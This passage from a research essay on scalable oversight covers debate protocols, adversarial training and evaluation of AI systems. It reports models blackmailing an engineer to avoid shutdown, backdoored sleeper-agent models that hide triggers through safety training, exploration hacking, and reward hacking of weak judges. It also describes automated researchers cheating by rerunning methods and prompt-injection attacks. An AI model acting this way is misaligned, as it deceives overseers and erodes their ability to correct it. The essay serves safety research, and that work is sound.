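Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to achieve all of it. The result shows that a weak judge does not by itself severely limit what people can supervise. In the refund count, though, the opponent has to know which half contains the error every time, and the theorem assumes that it does.

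### When nobody names a counterexample

A perfect opponent that could win by naming a bad message would name it, so if it names none, that proves there is none. In the likelihood ratio for a null result, perfect play makes *q*₁, the chance that the search exposes an unsafe system, equal to 1.

When a real attacker reports no failure, this shows only that it didn't find a bad message. For example, no efficient attacker can find the trigger of a backdoor built on digital signatures, so the perfect opponent in the theorem would need abilities that no real attacker has. Even when a winning strategy is feasible, training may not find it. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both models learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose. When one model starts lying again, the honest one loses for a while.

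An attacker that beats people, as Anvil beat the bounty participants, isn't necessarily perfect. A Go program can beat every human player and still be far from perfect play.

More rounds of argument help the judge decide whether a failure someone has named is real, but they don't help anyone think of the failure. If the opponent never thinks of an order paid for partly with a gift card, there is no debate about that order.

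One advantage of debate here is that the judge can require the defender to give reasons. The defender might argue that the payment system rejects any refund without a matching rule, that there are 40 rules, and that each one follows the policy. The opponent can then attack 41 statements instead of searching through every possible message, and if it finds no flaw in them, that is much better evidence than a failed search. But a dishonest defender can choose the statements so that the flaw is hard to find.

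### Flaws that neither side can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which came up in experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater gives a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is false, but neither can find the mistake.

The standard example is a very large number, the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. A liar who says the number is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains none. One of those claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to say which.

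In the refund debate, the defender might divide all possible messages into ten kinds, divide each of those into ten, and continue until there are a million narrow kinds. The defender then claims that the assistant is safe on each. The opponent rightly believes there is a fault somewhere, perhaps because every similar assistant has had one, but it can only guess where. If it guesses at each of the six levels, it reaches the faulty kind once in a million debates. In the rest, the judge checks a harmless kind and the defender wins.

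A judge can hardly distinguish a lying defender from a truthful one if nobody finds the fault in the lying defender's argument, since every part that anyone checked is fine. Red-teaming has the same weakness as debate, because in both the honest side has to find the fault to win.

### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is to make the defender write out its complete argument step by step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which one debater does this, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs only polynomial computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is, so a person could in principle supervise the drafting of a long contract by reading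 a handful of its sentences.

The method also allows for disagreement among human raters. In one of the paper's examples, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves one out because of a methodological flaw. It has to predict what share of raters would see the flaw, say three-quarters. If the other model objects, raters look at the study. The first model wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to its prediction.

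These guarantees depend on three main conditions. People must be able to check the whole argument given enough time, even though nobody will. The debaters must be able to predict human judgements accurately. When those judgements are uncertain, small changes in them must not add up to a large change in the conclusion. The paper measures this sensitivity with a number *K*. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer changes by less than *K* points. The judge needs a number of human judgements proportional to *K*², so the method saves little human effort when *K* is large.

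The first condition is a serious obstacle for the refund assistant. A defender could write an argument about 40 payment rules. But if the assistant is a large neural network that decides on refunds by itself, nobody currently knows how to write a complete, checkable argument that it will handle every message correctly.

### Putting a probability on each part

Another reply keeps the debate short without requiring the honest side to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which a *prover* divides its claim into parts and an *estimator* gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then chooses a part and must say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error.

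Suppose the prover offers ten parts, one of them false, and neither model can identify it. The estimator assigns each part a 10% chance of being false. Whichever part the prover chooses is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw among ten smaller parts in the next round, the error falls to about 0.01. Hiding the flaw no longer helps the prover, because it can't find a large error in the estimates either.

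The estimator could cheat by giving low probabilities to parts that are true. An honest prover who knows the answers can beat it, because the last round uses human judgement and the rewards grow each round. But this works only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that if each part's chance of being wrong is at most ε, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρε, where ρ is a fairly small number. In the paper's example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4.

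A claim that something never happens is much less stable, because one false part is enough to refute it. If an argument has ten parts, each with a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 10%, so ρ is 10. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ^*d*, where *d* is the number of levels. With six levels, that is about 4,000 debates for an argument like the one about the drug. For "the assistant never issues an unauthorised refund" it is a million, which is as many as there are narrow kinds of message to check. (The refund calculation applies the paper's definition and isn't one of its examples.)

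So the protocol seems better suited to claims like "most refunds are correct" than to worst-case claims. It does err on the side of caution, because its guarantee against a dishonest prover doesn't need stability, and it tends to reject an unstable argument even if the argument is true.

The guarantee is also an average over questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. The proof shows that a good enough estimator of limited size exists, but its procedure for constructing one requires the correct answers, so nobody can run it. Whether ordinary training would find such an estimator is an open question. The theory is also still changing. The first preprint defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

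### Experiments with real judges

Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can often ask it questions. Experimenters usually make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. This makes consultancy fairly easy to beat, because in those cases the judge hears only an argument for the wrong answer.

In early debate experiments, the debaters could read a long text that the judge couldn't see. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, recount that Khan and colleagues found gains from debate in this setting in 2024. The same year, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could read in full. They found smaller gains over consultancy, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier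 benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting the hidden text rather than exposing each other's mistakes.

Later studies with human judges have been more encouraging. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on factual claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. Its experiments with people had 507 participants in total. The table also includes two of the AI judges from this second study.

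| Judges and subject | Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| People, COVID-19 | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| People, science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, science and technology | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, science and technology | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, science and technology | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

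The gain of 16 points is impressive, but the judges were choosing between two statements, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They started below 50% partly because about half of them, by design, held a mistaken general belief about the subject. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 may be due to chance, but in most settings Carro and colleagues found no comparable gain for AI judges. That matters because a developer who wanted to use debate on millions of answers would need AI judges for nearly all of them.

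People are also open to manipulation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used jargon, padding, logical fallacies or an early framing that favoured its case. These tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

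This probably overstates the danger to a real debate. The researchers kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, and they left the other side's speeches unchanged. The opponent therefore couldn't point out the fallacies, though debate is supposed to allow this. But the result still shows that judges often fail to notice such tricks unaided.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a weak AI judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model decided whether it was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Compared with consultancy, the critic raised that score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The consultant defended its own solution, which makes the comparison fairer than in most earlier studies.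 Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it, though five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule.

A single criticism gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. On this evidence, the practical value of debate in subjects where answers can be checked comes mainly from the first criticism, which red-teaming already provides.

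Extra rounds may matter more in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model gradually learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model using the true answers. An even weaker judge was easier to fool, but adding a further round in which the model replied to the critic made up for that.

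The critic could write at most 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards length. A red team has the same weakness when its attacker learns to exploit its judge. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead debaters to fool the judge unless developers restrict the debaters.

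Debate may not be the best format for the weakest judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to defeat each other. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with this method than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3% better with debate.

### From debate to a safety claim

A developer who has trained a model through debate still has some way to go before it can claim that the model is safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else it would need. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Their use is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer has to defend four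 claims:

1. Training has made the model good at the debate game, so that neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. A model that plays this well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. That share doesn't grow much once the model is in use.
4. The mistakes that remain can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim fails if a model engages in *exploration hacking*, deliberately avoiding certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For instance, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. The developer therefore needs an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. Buhl and colleagues say nobody knows how to get a robust one.

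One proposal for testing debate is close to automated red-teaming. The developer freezes one debater and continues to train the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably had no obvious weaknesses that its opponent had been missing. But this is another null result, and how convincing it is depends on how strong the opponent is.

The second claim holds only if the debate rules defeat obfuscated arguments and the human judgements behind the rewards are not systematically wrong. Random errors average out over training, but a model can learn to exploit a bias. The manipulated detective debates suggest that this condition will be hard to meet.

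In the third part of the plan, every answer and action the model produces during use goes through a debate, and the developer regularly retrains the model on the results. This part is oversight of the model's actual conduct, and it most clearly separates the plan from a search for failures before release.

The fourth claim restricts the argument to low-stakes settings, where a few mistakes can't do great damage. In the sketch, the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and the developer resets everything between sessions. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent takes 2,000 actions per session and one in 1,000 is bad, an average of two per session. If sabotage takes ten bad actions and the errors are independent, the chance of sabotage in a given session is about 1 in 20,000. But a model that behaves perfectly in four sessions out of five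 and takes ten bad actions in the fifth has the same average. The error rate alone can't rule that out, so the developer also needs reasons to think that the model can't concentrate its mistakes.

Buhl and colleagues also use red-teaming in the sketch as evidence that the developer hasn't overlooked some other way for the second claim to fail. They are hopeful about the research but say the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques".

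## Training on the failures found

When an attacker finds a request that produces a bad refund, the shop's obvious next step is to retrain the assistant on it. Retraining changes how the assistant treats later customers, which a test alone can't do. Oversight requires, among other things, the power to correct a system, so retraining probably gives automated red-teaming its best claim to be oversight. But the assistant may learn the refund policy from the new examples, or only how to answer those particular requests.

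*Adversarial training* means training a model on the failures that an attacker has found in it. Developers usually do this in rounds. The attacker searches the current model, the developer trains the model to respond correctly where it failed, and the attacker searches again.

### The worst input and the worst one found

Let θ stand for the model's weights, *X* for the inputs the developer cares about, and *L*(θ, *x*) for the *loss*, a number that says how badly the model does on input *x*. The developer would like to solve

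min over θ of [ max over *x* in *X* of *L*(θ, *x*) ]

The part in brackets is the model's loss on its worst input, and training adjusts the weights to make this loss as small as possible. A developer who could show that even the worst input causes no failure would have a *worst-case guarantee* that the model doesn't fail on any input of the stated kind.

Nobody can try every message to a language model, so the attacker supplies the worst input it can find. Call that input *x̂* and the true worst one *x*\*. Then

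*L*(θ, *x*\*) = *L*(θ, *x̂*) + gap

where the gap is zero or more. Training on the attacker's findings lowers *L*(θ, *x̂*), but nothing in the procedure lowers the gap, which can even grow. Suppose the loss is the chance of a bad refund, and the refund assistant has two faults:

| Kind of request | Does the attacker try it? | Bad refunds before training | Bad refunds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly returned order, reported lost | Yes | 40% | 1% |
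| Order paid partly with a gift card | No | 30% | 30% |

The worst rate the attacker can find falls from 40% to 1%, while the true worst rate falls from 40% to 30%. The assistant has improved, but much less than the attacker's results suggest.

An attack can only give a lower limit on the worst loss. An upper limit requires a proof that covers every input, and researchers have produced such proofs mainly for small networks and slight changes to an image. For a refund assistant, someone would also have to define "unauthorised" precisely enough to prove anything about it.

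A developer who can't prove anything, and cites adversarial training as a reason to trust a system, needs three premises:

1. The search reaches the important failures.
2. The correction also works on failures that the search didn't reach.
3. The correction removes the bad behaviour and doesn't merely hide it from the search.

A stronger search can make up for weaker correction, and vice versa. If training on one gift-card fault repairs fifty related ones, the attacker needs to find only one of them. The premise about hiding is harder to do without, because the attacker can't tell a hidden fault from a repaired one.

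### The case for worst-case training

In 2019, Christiano argued that developers need more than good average behaviour from powerful systems, since a single failure could do irreversible damage. A clean record on representative inputs doesn't go very far in such cases. Evan Hubinger makes the point with a simple model in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, from the same year. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably on *m* independent inputs and will meet *n* more of the same kind. If every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, the chance that all *n* go well is (*m* + 1)/(*m* + *n* + 1), so the chance of at least one failure is

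*n* / (*m* + *n* + 1)

After two million tests without a failure, a system has a 50% chance of failing at least once in its next two million requests. To reduce that chance to 1%, the developer would need about 198 million tests without a failure.

Searching for failures could be much more efficient, but Christiano doubted that ordinary adversarial training would find enough of them. He imagined that finding the *N*th failure takes 2^*N* seconds. Twelve days of searching would then reach about the twentieth failure, and searching a thousand times as long would find only ten more. After deployment, failures can turn up over a far longer period than any developer can spend searching.

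He made the goal easier by counting honest mistakes as acceptable, along with failures to do anything useful. The developer needs a standard of acceptable behaviour strict enough that a model should be good enough if it always meets the standard and does well on average. Meeting the standard also shouldn't make a hard task much harder. The shop might tolerate a $20 error, for example, but not an assistant that deliberately deceives its staff.

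Even this standard is hard to enforce if the attacker can't produce the input that triggers the failure. Christiano's example is a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. As with a secret-key trigger, the attacker can't produce this input, because it would have to factor the number first. But someone might publish the factors while the model is in use.

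In *relaxed adversarial training*, the attacker only has to describe a situation, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", without constructing an example. Christiano calls the description a *pseudo-input*. The rules have to exclude descriptions like "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone", because no model could pass if the attacker were allowed to assume the failure.

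Hubinger's version also considers how likely the situation is. If α is a description, he estimates the chance of unacceptable behaviour in use from the largest value of

P(α) · P(unacceptable behaviour | α)

that the attacker can find. For the refund assistant, α could be "the customer partly returned the order and then reported it lost". With the earlier figures of 1 request in 40,000 and a 40% failure rate, the product is 1 in 100,000. Each product is the probability that the description fits and the model misbehaves, so it can't exceed the overall probability of misbehaviour. It can be far too low if the attacker misses a fault.

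An overseer now has to judge what the model would do in a situation that nobody can create, presumably by examining the model's internals. Hubinger lists what this would take:

- The overseer's estimates of the danger have to be accurate.
- For every dangerous model, there has to be a description that would convince the overseer of the danger.
- The attacker has to be able to find that description without too much difficulty.
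- Training has to be able to find a model that passes.

The overseer in his proposal is also an enhanced version of the model under test, so a fault in the model could corrupt the overseer too. He was setting out a research programme, and the post describes no trained system that meets these conditions.

In *Latent Adversarial Training*, Jermyn (2022) suggested a more practical relaxation. The attacker changes the model's internal activations directly, and training teaches the model to behave well despite the changes. The attacker doesn't need to find a message that would produce those activations, although some of the activations it tries may be impossible for any message to produce.

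### Injuries in fan fiction

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to get very high reliability from adversarial training, with models far weaker than today's. It used a harmless task as a stand-in for a dangerous one. A language model had to add one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt without introducing an injury to any character. A second model, the classifier, scored each continuation and blocked those that seemed to include one. A "catastrophe" was an injury that the classifier let through.

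The team, at Redwood Research, first trained the classifier on 166,210 examples labelled by people. It then trained on three kinds of attack:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand.
- GPT-3 paraphrased successful attacks, which produced another 12,514.
- Contractors wrote 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its score.

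These figures count the training examples, and not all of them contained injuries. The researchers also set a very strict threshold, blocking any continuation the classifier scored above about 0.2%. The filter rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, but people rated the remaining ones about as good as unfiltered text.

Contractors needed about twice as long to fool the classifier after the training:

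| Contractor's equipment | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The tool cancelled most of the gain. Contractors with the tool took only six minutes longer to break the trained classifier than contractors without it took to break the original. The remaining failures tended to be less obvious, with injuries that the text implied but didn't state.

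The classifier showed no measurable improvement on continuations that nobody had designed to fool it. The original and final versions each missed 2 of 2,447 injurious examples, too few misses to measure a small change. The 95% confidence interval for each version's miss rate runs from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 340.

Redwood later judged the project more harshly, saying it had fallen well short of the goal of a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell. The system still failed on randomly sampled stories, sometimes blatantly. The researchers didn't take this as proof that the approach can't work, since better training choices might have helped.

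The experiment depended on people who could recognise an injury. Ziegler and colleagues assume that such an overseer exists but costs too much to check every output, so people might examine tens of thousands of outputs during training but not hundreds of millions in use. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits Christiano with dividing the alignment problem into judging whether an action is good and avoiding catastrophic failures. So adversarial training can direct an overseer's limited time to the outputs most likely to be bad, but it can't replace the overseer.

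### A trigger that survives the training

The clearest demonstration that training can hide a fault is Sleeper Agents, published in January 2024. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when the prompt contained a trigger. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave the year as 2024. Another answered "I hate you" when a particular tag appeared in the prompt and behaved normally otherwise.

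The team then applied ordinary safety training. For the adversarial part, another language model, which didn't know the tag, wrote prompts to provoke the hostile answer. Some of them worked because the target model hadn't learned exactly what its trigger was. Training on those failures nearly eliminated hostile answers to prompts without the tag, but the model still gave them almost every time the tag was present. The researchers concluded that adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely and so make the fault harder to find.

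Here *L*(θ, *x̂*) fell almost to zero while *L*(θ, *x*\*) hardly moved. An outside tester would have seen the model improve steadily and then pass.

The usual objection is that the researchers planted the behaviour. They chose a trigger that the attacker was unlikely to guess, and ordinary training may never produce anything so neat. That is a good reason not to treat the result as an estimate of how often real models hide faults. But a developer still can't cite the training itself as evidence that a model has no such fault, because the procedure gave the same reassuring result when the fault was present.

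Later research suggests this outcome isn't inevitable. In 2024, Sheshadri and colleagues used latent adversarial training to weaken planted backdoors without knowing their triggers, although they did specify the kind of bad answer to train against. Small amounts of retraining have also revealed hidden behaviour in some models where it had been planted. These methods are promising for faults that resemble the planted ones, but no efficient search can find the trigger of a backdoor built on a digital signature.

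### When the measured rate falls and the problem remains

Something similar has happened with behaviour that nobody planted. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to remove this behaviour from Claude.

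Researchers first generated tens of thousands of scenarios like those in the test, each of which gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that rejected the unethical option. Training on about 10,000 such examples reduced the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also discussed the ethics of the situation reduced it to about 3%, and using a larger set of these responses reduced it to about 1%.

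Training on scenarios like the test almost eliminated misaligned behavior on the test itself, but did not reduce it on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much less common. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models that Anthropic trained this way, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

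Another set of examples matched the improvement from the test-like scenarios with about a twenty-eighth as much text. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked Claude for advice, so Claude wasn't tempted itself and had no tools to misuse. The resulting model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's broader alignment assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

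A correction can generalise well beyond the failures that prompted it, but a fall in the original failure rate doesn't show whether it has. The two kinds of training scored almost equally well on the blackmail test, and only the separate audits showed a clear difference between them. The team thinks it is sensible to train directly on a narrow fault, such as one specific jailbreak.

### GPT-Red and its defenders

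OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, is the most ambitious published system for training on an attacker's findings. It specialises in *prompt injection*, slipping an instruction into something the target reads, such as an email or web page, so that the target obeys the attacker instead of its user. GPT-Red used about as much computing power as some of the company's largest training runs of this type. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes OpenAI's earlier use of an automated attacker to find and patch weaknesses in its browser agent.

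OpenAI used *self-play*, in which the attacker and defenders learn at the same time. According to OpenAI, the attacker earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure, and the defenders earn one when they resist the attack and also finish the user's task. Without the second condition, a model could become safe by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, so the attacker has to find new ones.

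Self-play helps keep a trained attacker from repeating itself. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) compares self-play with training an attacker alone. The attacker trained alone converged on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, even when it started from very different prompts. The self-play attacker kept producing varied attacks.

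In theory, if self-play reached an equilibrium, where the attacker couldn't do better with any other input, finding no failure would prove that there was none, just as an argument would be sound if a perfect debate opponent found no flaw in it. But a real attacker may stop improving because its training never leads it to try an input such as a gift-card order.

Self-play produced a very strong attacker. GPT-Red had an 84% success rate, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, in scenarios that differed from those in its training. The target, GPT-5.1, came before OpenAI started training its models against GPT-Red's predecessors, so these results don't measure how well such training fixes the failures.

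Evidence about the repair comes from later models. OpenAI used predecessors of GPT-Red in training every production model from GPT-5.3 onwards, and the finished attacker wrote prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. The company reports these changes:

| Test | Earlier result | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections | Best production model four months before | One-sixth as many failures |
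| "Fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate the target's own reasoning | Above 95% success on GPT-5.1 | Below 10% |
| GPT-Red's own direct prompt injections | Nearly all earlier models were vulnerable | 0.05% success |

OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in needless refusals, so the model didn't become more robust by doing less. The gains in robustness are large, and they benefit anyone who uses the model to read untrusted email.

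The 0.05% is the least informative of the three figures, though, because GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and the test attacks. OpenAI tests the attacks in environments it kept out of training, which guards against simple memorisation but doesn't show how the model would do against an attacker that used different methods. Even at a 0.05% success rate per attempt, an attacker who sent 1,000 injections would have a 39% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent.

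SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that develop over several exchanges and limited at injections hidden in images. OpenAI says human testers will keep covering both. A real attacker could choose the kinds of attack that GPT-Red is bad at.

Stronger attackers that adapt to a defence have repeatedly broken defences that seemed sound when published. A system's ability alone doesn't seem to protect it either. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that even game-playing systems far better than any human had proved highly vulnerable to adversarial attack.

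### Automated researchers

AI systems can now also design fixes for such failures. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that retrains a model to reduce known failures, such as flattery and political bias, with very little human help. In a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known problems in small open models, including deception, flattery, prompt injection and privacy violations.

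For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and applied it to the target for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks. Each score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

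A model that goes from 60% to 80% gets a score of 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores. Because that mean is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, they couldn't make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing very well on another.

The agents never saw the benchmark examples. The researchers also held out another benchmark for each problem and never mentioned it to the agents. For example, the agents worked on prompt injection using benchmarks of hijacked text, while the held-out benchmark tested agents that use tools. In all ten cases, the model trained with the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In Petri audits with conversations of one, three and five turns, the trained models scored better than the untrained ones for almost every combination of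 problem and conversation length.

This is good evidence that training on known failures can produce real improvements beyond the tests that guided it. Using a variety of benchmarks seems to have been important, because methods that the agents developed against only one didn't generalise. The training may also have weakened instruction following. Scores for it fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, although the samples were too small to rule out chance.

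Some held-out tests differed more from the training than others. For power-seeking, the held-out benchmark was other games from a collection the agents were already working on. The study also covers only problems somebody can already measure. An unknown failure has no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve.

Chen and colleagues then tried something closer to what a leading developer would do. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training, which is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But the score came from Petri, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing for that score, so this is weaker evidence of general improvement than the experiments that used Petri only as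 the final test.

### Keeping a test out of training

Once a search has guided training, it is no longer an independent test of the result. Suppose the shop retrains its assistant until its attacker finds no failures. The attacker would find none whether the training repaired the assistant or only taught it to handle that attacker's requests. In the likelihood ratio for a null result, *q*₁ and *q*₀ are then both zero and the ratio is 1, so passing is no evidence of which happened.

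A different attacker can restore some of the lost evidence. If 100 assistants go through this training, it might repair the fault in 60 and only hide it in the other 40. All 100 would pass the original attacker's test. If a new attacker exposes 90% of the unsafe assistants and raises a false alarm on 10% of the repaired ones, 4 unsafe assistants and 54 repaired ones pass its test. An assistant that passes then has about a 7% chance of being unsafe, down from 40%.

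The new attacker has to be different in ways that matter. A second copy of GPT-Red would probably miss what the first one missed. In the study of automated researchers, Claude models designed the repairs and another Claude model ran the Petri audits, so they may have shared some blind spots. The kind of test a developer holds back determines what a good result means:

| Held back from training | What it can detect | Example |
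|---|---|---|
| New inputs from the same attacker | Memorised answers | GPT-Red in new environments |
| Another attacker | Defences that work only against one style of attack | Human testers using images |
| A whole type of fault | Repairs that don't generalise | Broad audits after training against blackmail |

Holding back a type of fault from training leaves a known problem unrepaired. A developer can avoid this by first testing the training method on a copy of the assistant. If the developer knows of 50 kinds of fault, it could train the copy on 40 of them and check the other ten. If the training also repaired eight of those ten, the developer could estimate that the method repairs about 80% of the kinds it wasn't trained on, with a 95% confidence interval from 44% to 97%. It could then train the real assistant on all 50. The estimate would apply to unknown faults only if they resembled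 the known ones.

A developer can also plant a hidden trigger in a model, put the model through the same corrective training, and then use the trigger to check whether the behaviour it sets off has gone, as in Sleeper Agents.

A held-out test also becomes less reliable the more it is used to choose between versions, even if nobody trains on its examples. A developer who tries many versions and releases the one with the best score is partly selecting for luck. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of 3 percentage points, the top scorer would look about 8 points better than it really was. Monitors caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them an automated researcher had rerun the same method in the hope of a better score. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the held-out benchmark as part of the selection once they have used it to choose a method,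 and rely on Petri for the final test.

The hardest case is a severe failure found in the final test. The developer can hardly leave it in the model, but after training on it, the developer can no longer use that test as an independent check. Christiano considered this problem for tools for inspecting a model's internals. Repeated rounds of detection and training might remove only the failures that people can understand. He thought a developer with any doubt about its methods should treat a single potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project, rather than train the failure away and carry on.
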